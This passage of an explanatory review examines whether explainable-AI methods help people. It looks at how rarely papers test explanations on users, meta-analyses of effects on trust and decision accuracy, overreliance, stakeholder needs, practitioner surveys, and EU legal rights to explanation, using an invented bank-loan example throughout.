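The researchers also sketched three experiments, on tumour images, hiring and intensive care. In the intensive care design, nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free bed. They choose once alone and again after seeing an AI system's ranking, which is right 80% of the time. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, another sees it with counterfactual explanations, and a third sees it with feature attributions. The researchers would record how often the nurses choose the right patient and separately report the cases where the AI was wrong. The design has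 no results yet, but it would let teams compare two very different kinds of explanation on the same task without first agreeing on a measure of faithfulness.

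## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Experiments like the one planned for intensive care nurses are uncommon in this field. In the best-known estimate, Suh and colleagues concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues began with the 18,254 papers that matched their keywords for explainable AI. A second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase suggesting a test with people, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". That left 253, and three people scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic and found no evaluation by people in another 109. In some of those 109, the researchers said their method was explainable by design and so didn't need a test. In others, they only compared its output with labels that people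 had written. The remaining 128 papers, 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people in some way.

The second search is the weak point. It looks for "human", "user" or a close variant just before a form of one of seven words: experiment, test, trial, evaluate, validate, feedback and interview. "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 doctors" would fail unless it also contained a phrase that matches, such as "user evaluation". Nora Smith, one of the team, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that whether a paper uses human evaluators should be easy to answer, "but it gets messy real fast".

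The team didn't check the other 18,001 papers by hand, so 128 is a minimum. One per cent of the total is about 183 papers, so the headline figure is wrong if the search missed 55 or more. It probably missed more than that. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies. If only a third of those were among the 18,254, the share would be above 1%, and if all of them were, it would be at least 3.3%.

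The review of explainable AI in healthcare discussed earlier provides a second estimate, because its team searched five databases for user studies in every field before narrowing the results to healthcare. After reading titles and abstracts, the team had 1,346 candidates. It later examined 274 healthcare papers among them and found that 84 had no evaluation with users. If the same proportion held for all the candidates, about 930 would include a user evaluation, which is 5% of Suh and colleagues' total. These papers come from different searches, so neither 3.3% nor 5% is a true share, but both suggest that the real figure is a few per cent.

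Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

Smaller samples usually give higher rates of user testing. The survey of 617 conference papers found user studies in 11%, and Nauta and colleagues found them in about a fifth of the papers they reviewed. Suh and colleagues also cite two smaller reviews. Wells and Bednarz found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and Miller and colleagues found none in 23 workshop papers from 2017. Samples like these consist mostly of papers about explanation, whereas a keyword search also finds papers that only mention it. The evidence therefore supports a rate of a few per cent for all papers that use the field's vocabulary, and roughly 10–20% for papers at the main computer science conferences.

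Some papers don't need to test whether their explanations help people. Suh and colleagues accept that when scientists use an explanation to discover how something in nature works, other experts can check the discovery directly. They think such papers are a small minority, and they compare the rest to a drug company that sells a medicine without clinical trials because the biology looks promising.

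### What the tests leave out

A paper counts as tested in these figures even if the test was poor. Of Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part and 3 gave only an approximate number. In many, college students judged explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three specialists. In many papers, the evaluation consisted of asking people whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one contained obvious mistakes.

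Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults in a larger set of 607 papers. Most of the user studies in these papers lacked a comparison with a baseline, a placebo explanation, a discussion of limitations, or enough detail for others to repeat them. Most also used participants and settings that differed greatly from those the explanations were meant for.

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers LIME's reasons for each prediction, and the officers make good decisions 75% of the time. To learn whether the reasons helped, the bank needs a comparison group that sees only the predictions. If that group scores 72%, the three extra points could still come from something other than the reasons, since officers who see any text beside a prediction may slow down and reread the application. A placebo explanation tests for this. It looks like the real one but contains no information about the model, for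 example by listing features picked at random. If officers given the placebo also score 75%, the information in LIME's reasons did not improve their decisions.

In the healthcare review, the team kept only 82 of 274 papers after applying its standards. It rejected 84 because they had no user study, 39 because they had not evaluated the explanation itself, and 19 because they left out details the team needed. Another 19 had used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI system. In 18, the participants lacked relevant knowledge; for example, people without medical training judged predictions about breast cancer. The team excluded a few others for different reasons. It found no consensus on what to measure, though most papers chose understanding, trust or performance.

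Even a careful test may apply only to the kind of people who took it. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed over 200 user studies and found that most sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Psychologists have found that the explanations people give differ significantly between many Western, individualist countries and many non-Western, often collectivist ones, but nobody knows how far those differences extend to explanations of AI. Most of the more than 30 literature reviews of this research that Peters and Carman examined did not raise the issue.

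Inconsistent reporting makes results harder to combine. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of research with users, recommends standard reporting guidelines so that researchers can compare studies. The meta-analyses below had to leave out experiments because of inconsistent reporting. In one, the author asked research teams for missing statistics and excluded eight articles because nobody replied.

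### Trust and understanding

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, examined 97 papers with user studies and sorted the studies' measures into trust, understanding, usability and the performance of people working with AI. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so the claim that explanations help is unclear unless researchers say which one they measured.

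The most consistent effect of explanations is to increase users' trust, which may or may not be a benefit. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust. More trust would help the bank if its model is usually right and its officers ignore it. But if the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants, more trust in those cases would lead to more bad decisions.

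AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Stand-ins for the conference's organisers did a simplified version of the task, some with explanations from popular methods, which made them more confident. The researchers then tried the simpler approach of highlighting sentences in the submitted paper that resembled text in the reviewer's profile, without explaining the model. Participants did better with the highlights than with either the model explanations or no explanation. They seem to have needed help finding the relevant parts of two long documents more than an account of why a model had matched them.

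People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, mentions evidence that people who rely on SHAP frequently misunderstand it, and Suh and colleagues cite work showing that experts can be vastly overconfident about methods they helped to design. Asking loan officers whether an explanation was clear is therefore a weak test. Asking them to predict the model's decision on the next application is better, but it still measures only how well they understand the model. An officer could predict the model's mistakes perfectly and still accept them.

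### Effects on decisions

Most evidence on decision quality concerns people who make a choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. An early experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), could isolate the effect of an explanation because it compared people who had no AI help, people who saw a prediction, and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations made no particular difference.

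*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer et al., 2022) combined the results of the few suitable experiments, which came from nine articles. It also found that people did better with explained AI than with no help, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone.

Later meta-analyses report results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If the typical spread of loan officers' scores is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means one group scored about 5 points higher on average.

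| Analysis | Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI with explanation, against AI prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
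| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with generative AI, against person alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The second row bears most directly on explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was right or wrong. More than 7,700 people took part in the comparison between predictions with explanations and predictions alone. With the spread assumed above, a *g* of 0.09 corresponds to less than one percentage point.

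Even that may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias by asking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had reported all their results. In the experiments with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.11 where Haag had some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

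Haag also compared types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions such as SHAP, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to counterfactuals, whose main use is to tell an applicant how to get a different result. People in the experiments were asked to classify cases, so they didn't need that information. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

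In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the team suggested that researchers put less effort into that question.

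The right comparison depends on why a person is involved. If the law requires a loan officer to make the final decision, the bank should test whether the officer does better with the explanation than with the prediction alone. If the officer is there only to improve accuracy, the bank should also check that the officer and model together are more accurate than the model alone. A company that only compares officers who use its system with unaided officers can claim a large benefit from its "explainable AI" even when nearly all of that benefit comes from the prediction.

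The newest analysis is a little more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and its October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002), but this comparison doesn't isolate what explanations add to the AI's answer. The team tested many characteristics of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and it warns that the associations may not be causal. Experiments with explanations could also have used better models or easier tasks. A chatbot's explanation may also contain facts that help with the task, whether or not it describes how the chatbot reached its answer.

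### When people follow the wrong advice

People who get help from an AI can do worse than the AI alone because they have to decide in each case whether to follow its advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on different tasks.

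| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI would get 27 of 100 typical bird photographs wrong. Since people with AI got 90 right, they must have avoided at least 17 of those mistakes. With the hotel reviews, people with AI scored 4 points below the AI alone, so they must have overturned correct advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

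A good explanation should help people who are bad at judging when an AI is wrong, but a persuasive one can just make them agree with the AI more. In an invented example, a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Officers who see only its predictions overrule it 14 times, correctly in 8 cases and mistakenly in 6, so they make 80 + 8 − 6 = 82 right decisions. Officers who also see explanations overrule it only 6 times, correctly in 4 cases and mistakenly in 2, and also make 82 right decisions. A trust questionnaire would show a clear improvement, and an accuracy test would show no change. Neither would show that the officers with explanations let through 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, compared with 12 for those without. The intensive care design avoids this problem by separately reporting the cases where the AI was wrong.

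### Whether people had a chance to learn

These experiments may understate what explanations can do, because most of them didn't let people find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with feedback.

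Feedback seemed to help only when people also had explanations. When people got explanations without feedback, they did worse with AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, they did better than that baseline (*g* = 0.30). A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation go with wrong predictions. A loan officer who learns the outcomes might notice that the model tends to be wrong when its main reason is a short credit history, and overrule it in those cases. Without the outcomes, the officer could judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

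This evidence is weak. The positive result comes from only 24 of the 370 comparisons, its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero, and no experiment in the collection assigned feedback at random. Even if the finding holds, it will be hard to use in lending, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Feedback is much quicker in some other jobs, such as classifying images when a laboratory test soon shows whether the classification was right.

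### What an explanation is worth

When an experiment finds little effect, researchers can't easily tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement. To separate the two, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation's value by the expected improvement it makes possible in a particular decision. Researchers then have to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the payoff for each combination, what the decision-maker knows at the time, and a representative set of cases.

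Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. The bank makes £1,000 on each loan that is repaid, loses £3,000 on each default, and makes nothing when it refuses. A model uses the application data to sort people into two groups. Group A has 70 people, of whom 66 would repay, and group B has 30, of whom 14 would repay. Lending to all of group A would earn £66,000 − £12,000 = £54,000, while lending to all of group B would lose £34,000. An ideal decision-maker who knew these rates would lend only to group A. The experimental results for loan officers below are invented.

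| Who decides | Loans repaid | Defaults | Profit per applicant | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who lends to everyone | 80 | 20 | £200 | 80% |
| Officers alone | 66 | 14 | £240 | 72% |
| Officers with the prediction | 68 | 10 | £380 | 78% |
| Officers with the prediction and an explanation | 66 | 8 | £420 | 78% |
| Ideal decision-maker with the application data | 66 | 4 | £540 | 82% |

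Hullman describes three values that researchers can calculate from results like these. The *theoretic value* is what an ideal decision-maker gains from the application data compared with making the same decision for everyone, here £540 − £200 = £340. The *potential complementary value* is what the ideal decision-maker gains from the data when they already know the officers' own judgements. In this example, an ideal decision-maker who had only those judgements could do no better than follow them, so the value is £540 − £240 = £300. The *behavioural value* is how much the explanation changes the result in practice, here £420 − £380 = £40.

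Researchers can calculate the first two before they show anybody an explanation. Suppose the application data barely distinguished good borrowers from bad, so that the ideal decision-maker earned only £210. No explanation drawn from the data could then earn the bank more than another £10 per applicant. An experiment with loan officers would not be worth running, because researchers would learn nothing about the explanation method if they found no effect. The possible gain here was much larger. Officers with the prediction earned £160 less than the ideal decision-maker, and the explanation closed a quarter of that gap.

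An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from the explanation itself. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the application and the model, so the scores contain no information about the borrower that wasn't already in the application. Hullman thinks this may be why some researchers conclude that such explanations can't be useful. But an explanation can help real loan officers notice something in the application that they would have missed. New information about the outcome, such as the probability that this prediction is correct, can also help them. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count estimates of uncertainty as explainable AI.

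The table also shows why accuracy can be the wrong measure. Officers made 78 correct decisions both with and without the explanation, so an analysis like Haag's would find no effect, although the bank earned £40 more per applicant with it. The explanation led officers to avoid two defaults but also to refuse two people who would have repaid. The bank gained because a default costs three times what a good loan earns. A policy of lending to everyone produces more correct decisions than any of the officers made, but earns the least.

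Guo and colleagues' method lets researchers compare a counterfactual with a set of SHAP scores without agreeing on what an explanation is, but they must agree on the decision and its payoffs, which can be just as hard. The explanation was worth £40 per applicant to the bank, whose payoffs were used above, but it may have harmed applicants, since 14 creditworthy people were refused with it and 12 without it. An explanation can also show that the payoffs were wrong. One reader of Hullman's article imagined a loan officer who learns that the model marked an applicant down for insecure employment, and that the employment is insecure because the applicant is transgender. The officer then approves the loan on principle. In the calculation, this would count as a worse decision if the loan was a bad risk. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is badly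 specified.

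## Why the research misses what stakeholders need

An explanation that helps a bank earn an extra £40 per applicant may not help the applicants it refuses. To judge whether explanations work, researchers have to specify whose need they want to meet and how the explanation would meet it. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps: a method produces information about a system, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding satisfies the person's need. Circumstances affect the last two steps. For example, a loan officer with two minutes for each application will get less from a long list of reasons than one with an hour.

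Separating the steps makes a failure easier to locate. The method may have produced the wrong information, the person may have misunderstood it, or the person may have understood it but found it unhelpful. An experiment that measures only the final result doesn't show which of these happened.

Langer and colleagues sort stakeholders into five classes: developers, users, affected parties, deployers and regulators. When a bank uses a model to assess loans, the loan officer is a user, the applicant is an affected party and the bank is the deployer. One person can belong to several classes.

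The team also drew up a list of 29 needs, from fixing bugs to informed consent, based on more than 100 publications. Most of those publications only asserted that explanations would help. For trust, the need with the most sources, 67 made the claim without testing it. Eleven tested it. Two of those found clear evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. When a publication didn't say who had a need, Langer and colleagues chose the stakeholder class themselves, mostly by common sense. The list is therefore a good record of what researchers think people need, but a weaker guide to what people would say if asked.

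### One refused loan, four chains

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant, and SHAP gives the applicant's postcode a large score. The network's developer wants to know whether the postcode is causing bad predictions. They are in the best position of anyone involved to find out, because they can change the postcode and run the network again. Without that check, the score may mislead them, since it doesn't guarantee how the output would respond to a change. Even if they know that the postcode matters, they still don't know whether to remove it, collect better data or restrict how the network uses it. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for this distance between what people want from a model and the technical change that would achieve it.

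The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the network on this application. The officer may understand the SHAP scores perfectly and still not know what to do, because the scores describe how the network arrived at a 55% risk, not whether 55% is right for this person. A warning that the network is often wrong about people with short credit histories would help more.

The bank may not give the applicant any explanation. If it sends a counterfactual saying that the application would have been approved with an income of £45,000, the applicant will probably understand it, and it may help someone who is about to start a better-paid job. It won't help an applicant who suspects that the postcode was the real reason. Even an applicant who learns that it was needs someone at the bank with the authority to change the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to research showing that explanations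 can frustrate people who have no control over the system.

A regulator wants to know whether the network treats some groups of applicants unlawfully. An explanation of one refusal can't show this, however accurate it is. The bank could combine SHAP scores from thousands of applications, but the regulator would also want information from the bank's records, including refusal and default rates for each group and a description of the training data.

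Langer and colleagues also distinguish between meeting a need and being able to tell that it is met. The network may treat every group lawfully even though the regulator cannot confirm this. An explanation can directly help only with telling whether the network discriminates, and if it does, somebody still has to change it.

### Who gets explanations, and what they get

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 50 people from 30 organisations. Most of the explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and few went to the people the models' decisions affected. The interviews predate today's language models, so they are evidence about the field's first years, not current practice.

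For *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a team led by the psychologist Robert Hoffman looked at what researchers were building. The team started with 165 reports and kept the 33 that described systems with real examples of their explanations. These reports covered 34 systems, which the team placed on a seven-level scale by how much each helps a person work out how the AI behaves. The table applies the scale to lending and counts the scores the paper lists for individual systems.

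| Level | What a loan officer might get | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | The inputs that mattered most | 9 |
| 2. Successes | Past applications the network judged correctly | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Past applications it judged wrongly | 2 |
| 4. Reasoning | A rule, such as requiring at least 23 satisfactory accounts | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | The reason it misjudges self-employed applicants | 0 |
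| 6. Exploration | The result if the applicant's income had been £45,000 | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the network and improve its explanations | 2 |

Afroogh and colleagues cite this analysis as showing that most explanations are shallow and inadequate. The scores are less negative than that, with 14 systems at the top two levels and 14 at the bottom three. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* counts 11 at the top two levels, although its individual scores give 14, and concludes that the field is making progress. That conclusion is also weakly supported, since it rests partly on five of the 11 being from 2020 or later, the sample is small, and the team's raters initially agreed on only about half the scores.

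Higher-level explanations may not help people understand a system better. The team left this question open, and only 11 of the original 165 reports described experiments with people. Many reports didn't make clear whether the system or the researchers had written an example explanation, or whether it was meant for end users, developers or readers of the paper. Researchers can hardly design an explanation for its readers' needs if they haven't decided who those readers are.

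In *Explainable AI*, the same team (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) asked 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems about their experiences and what they wanted, in interviews averaging 23 minutes. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. More wanted to know about the data, including what the developers had trained the system on and whether it resembled the data the system was now getting. They also wanted to see cases at the edge of what the system could handle, and to try things out for themselves.

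Many people in the group wanted access to a person who could answer questions. One sat next to a system's developers to ask them questions, and had also learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from any official explanation. A list of SHAP scores provides almost none of this help. But these were senior or mid-career professionals with postgraduate degrees, and none was in the position of a refused loan applicant, who usually can't question the bank's developers.

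### What practitioners reported in 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues later surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
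| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into existing work | 13 | 38.2% |
| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

The last row seems to conflict with the others. An explanation that people can't fully check may still help them, for example by leading them to a fault that they then confirm by other means. People may also feel helped by a wrong explanation because they believe it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they had misunderstood and misused. The survey collected opinions about the benefit but didn't measure it, so its results don't distinguish between these cases.

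The survey is also small. Even if its 34 respondents were a random sample, the true share of people who don't know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. They weren't, because people chose whether to take part, and those who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry. The survey is therefore better evidence that these difficulties exist than of how common they are in companies.

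Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. All nine found them at least moderately helpful, and seven found them significantly helpful. Rudin would expect this, but nine people who chose their own methods can't prove her right. Three of the nine also found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, so a model that its developer can follow may still be hard for an applicant to understand.

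Businesses don't seem to be pushing hard for better explanations. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 36% of respondents considered explainability a relevant AI risk and 23% said their organisation was actively reducing it, down from 40% and 26% in 2024. Explainability ranked eighth of 15 risks. Inaccuracy ranked first, with 74% considering it relevant and 71% actively reducing it. The survey left out China, and a drop of three or four points may mean little. Some companies may also count a legal duty to explain decisions under regulatory compliance, which 63% considered a relevant risk.

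### Five proposed causes

The oldest criticism is that AI researchers design explanations for people like themselves, as Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued in the 2017 paper about inmates running the asylum. Liao, Zhang and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2022 in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, arguing that research on algorithms often doesn't start from well-defined needs of the people who will use them. This fits what happens in practice, where engineers were the main audience for explanations in 2020. Of the 34 people in the 2026 survey, 21 had produced explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, compared with 10 for non-experts.

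But engineers may also be the main audience because explanations help them most. They have access to the model, so they can check whether an explanation is correct and act on it. The focus on engineers is well documented, but audience counts don't show whether researchers ignored applicants or tried to help them and failed, so any claim about their motive is conjecture.

Another suggestion, implicit in Moshkovitz and colleagues' advice to reviewers, is that conferences favour new methods. This is plausible, and many researchers would recognise it from experience, but the main evidence is that 77% of surveyed papers proposed a new method. Those papers had all been accepted, so the figure can't show whether reviewers prefer method papers. That would require comparing the acceptance rates of method papers and other papers on explanation. The figure may also simply reflect how often machine learning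 researchers propose new methods on any subject.

Cost may well explain why tests with experts are rare, but it doesn't explain why so many papers have no test with anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid studies with people because such studies are slow and expensive, but describe this as anecdotal. Researchers in human-computer interaction face similar costs and run many more of these studies, so custom must matter too. Some studies are also cheap: Liao and colleagues paid crowd workers $6 each for a survey that took most of them 20 to 40 minutes, so paying the 37 who finished cost about $220 before any fees. Studying loan officers or doctors doing real work would cost far more, and cheap substitutes can mislead. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to predict a model's output was a poor guide to how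 they would do on a real task.

There is better evidence that the disciplines are separate. Langer and colleagues describe the literature as spread across "largely disconnected disciplines", and the citation data discussed earlier show computer scientists relying on a handful of works from law and philosophy. It is harder to say whether the separation causes the gap. Computer scientists could read more psychology and still design for engineers, and a team could meet applicants' needs by talking to them, without reading any psychology.

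The final suggestion is that nobody turns needs into requirements, and it has the most direct evidence. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed published lists of explanation requirements and found them far too vague for an engineer to build from. They call the wishes in their own interviews "desirements" for this reason. Langer's list, for example, describes the need for fairness as assessing and increasing a system's actual fairness. A requirement for the bank would specify the groups to compare, the largest acceptable difference between their refusal rates, and the people who must be able to check it.

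Writing requirements for each class of stakeholder would still not suit everyone. Hoffman and colleagues found that people in the same class could want different things, often because they had more than one role, while people in different classes could want the same thing. IBM's demonstration, which has separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, is a sensible start, but a loan officer who also trains new staff may need parts of all three.

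### What the law asks for

The GDPR entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved, so banks in the EU can't treat the applicant's needs as optional. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

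The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

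The ruling therefore requires information that is both accurate and understandable. LIME's reasons may be inaccurate because they describe a simple imitation of the network. ISO/IEC accept a justification that gives only a sufficient reason for the decision, which would also be inaccurate if the network had used something else. A counterfactual comes close to the Court's suggestion, and the bank can check that it is true, but on its own it doesn't tell the applicant which data the bank used or how. A short points model could show both.

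Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, if they are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so the text may have changed.

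No attribution method can show a system's role in a procedure. Suppose the bank's officers are free to overrule the network but never open an application that it rates above 50%. The network then decides those cases in practice, but this could be learned only from the bank's records or staff. The SHAP scores for those refusals would be the same whether or not an officer had studied the applications.

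Only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave regulatory compliance as a goal. In Stanford HAI's survey, by contrast, 60% of organisations said the GDPR influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act.

### Testing explanations for a particular use

As a remedy, Liao and colleagues propose that researchers first choose a context of use and then test the qualities that matter most in it, rather than hold every explanation to one standard. To identify these qualities, the team took 12 criteria and six contexts from the literature. The contexts were improving a model, assessing what a system can do, supporting a decision, adapting how much control to give a system, learning about a subject, and auditing a model.

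The team asked 35 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how important each criterion was in each context. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan assessment or medical diagnosis. In addition, 32 crowd workers with investing experience rated the criteria for an AI investment adviser, after some training on what the criteria meant. The table shows average ratings from both groups for three of the contexts.

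| Criterion | Assessing the system | Supporting a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Suited to the person's preferences | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |

For the bank, an explanation could therefore work for one purpose and fail for another. A regulator's auditor needs broad coverage and can tolerate an explanation that is hard to read, while a loan officer can do without full coverage but needs to know when the network is unsure. Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain. Testing whether officers can predict the network's output would not measure this.

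The ratings also don't match what researchers have been measuring. Coherence, meaning agreement with what a person already knows, ranked tenth of the 12 criteria overall, but Nauta and colleagues found that it was among the properties papers tested most often.

The experts' ratings varied by context but not detectably by application. The survey could easily have missed a difference between applications, because its 35 experts were divided among five of them, about seven each. If ratings generally don't depend on the application, a good test for audits of loan models might also work for audits of medical ones, which would save a lot of effort.

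These ratings are opinions about what would matter, since nobody in the study used an explanation to audit a model or decide on a loan. Of the 35 experts, 32 were researchers, the group accused of designing explanations for themselves. The crowd workers' ratings provide some check on this. They broadly agreed with the experts about the contexts, but gave much more weight to whether an explanation suits the person's preferences. For assessing a system, they ranked this joint first, while the experts ranked it ninth.

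The six contexts also leave out the refused applicant. None covers contesting a decision or getting a different one next time, though Liao and colleagues mention another taxonomy that includes getting a different decision. A bank could follow the scheme carefully for its developers, officers and auditors and still have no standard for what it tells the people it turns down.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers go beyond opinions by treating each quality as a hypothesis about a particular task, and testing it with people before replacing those tests with an automatic measure. For example, the bank could give some officers explanations that stay much the same for similar applicants and others explanations that vary more, then count how many of the network's errors each group catches. If the two groups did equally well, a high stability score would be no reason to choose a method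 for loan officers, even if experts had rated stability highly.
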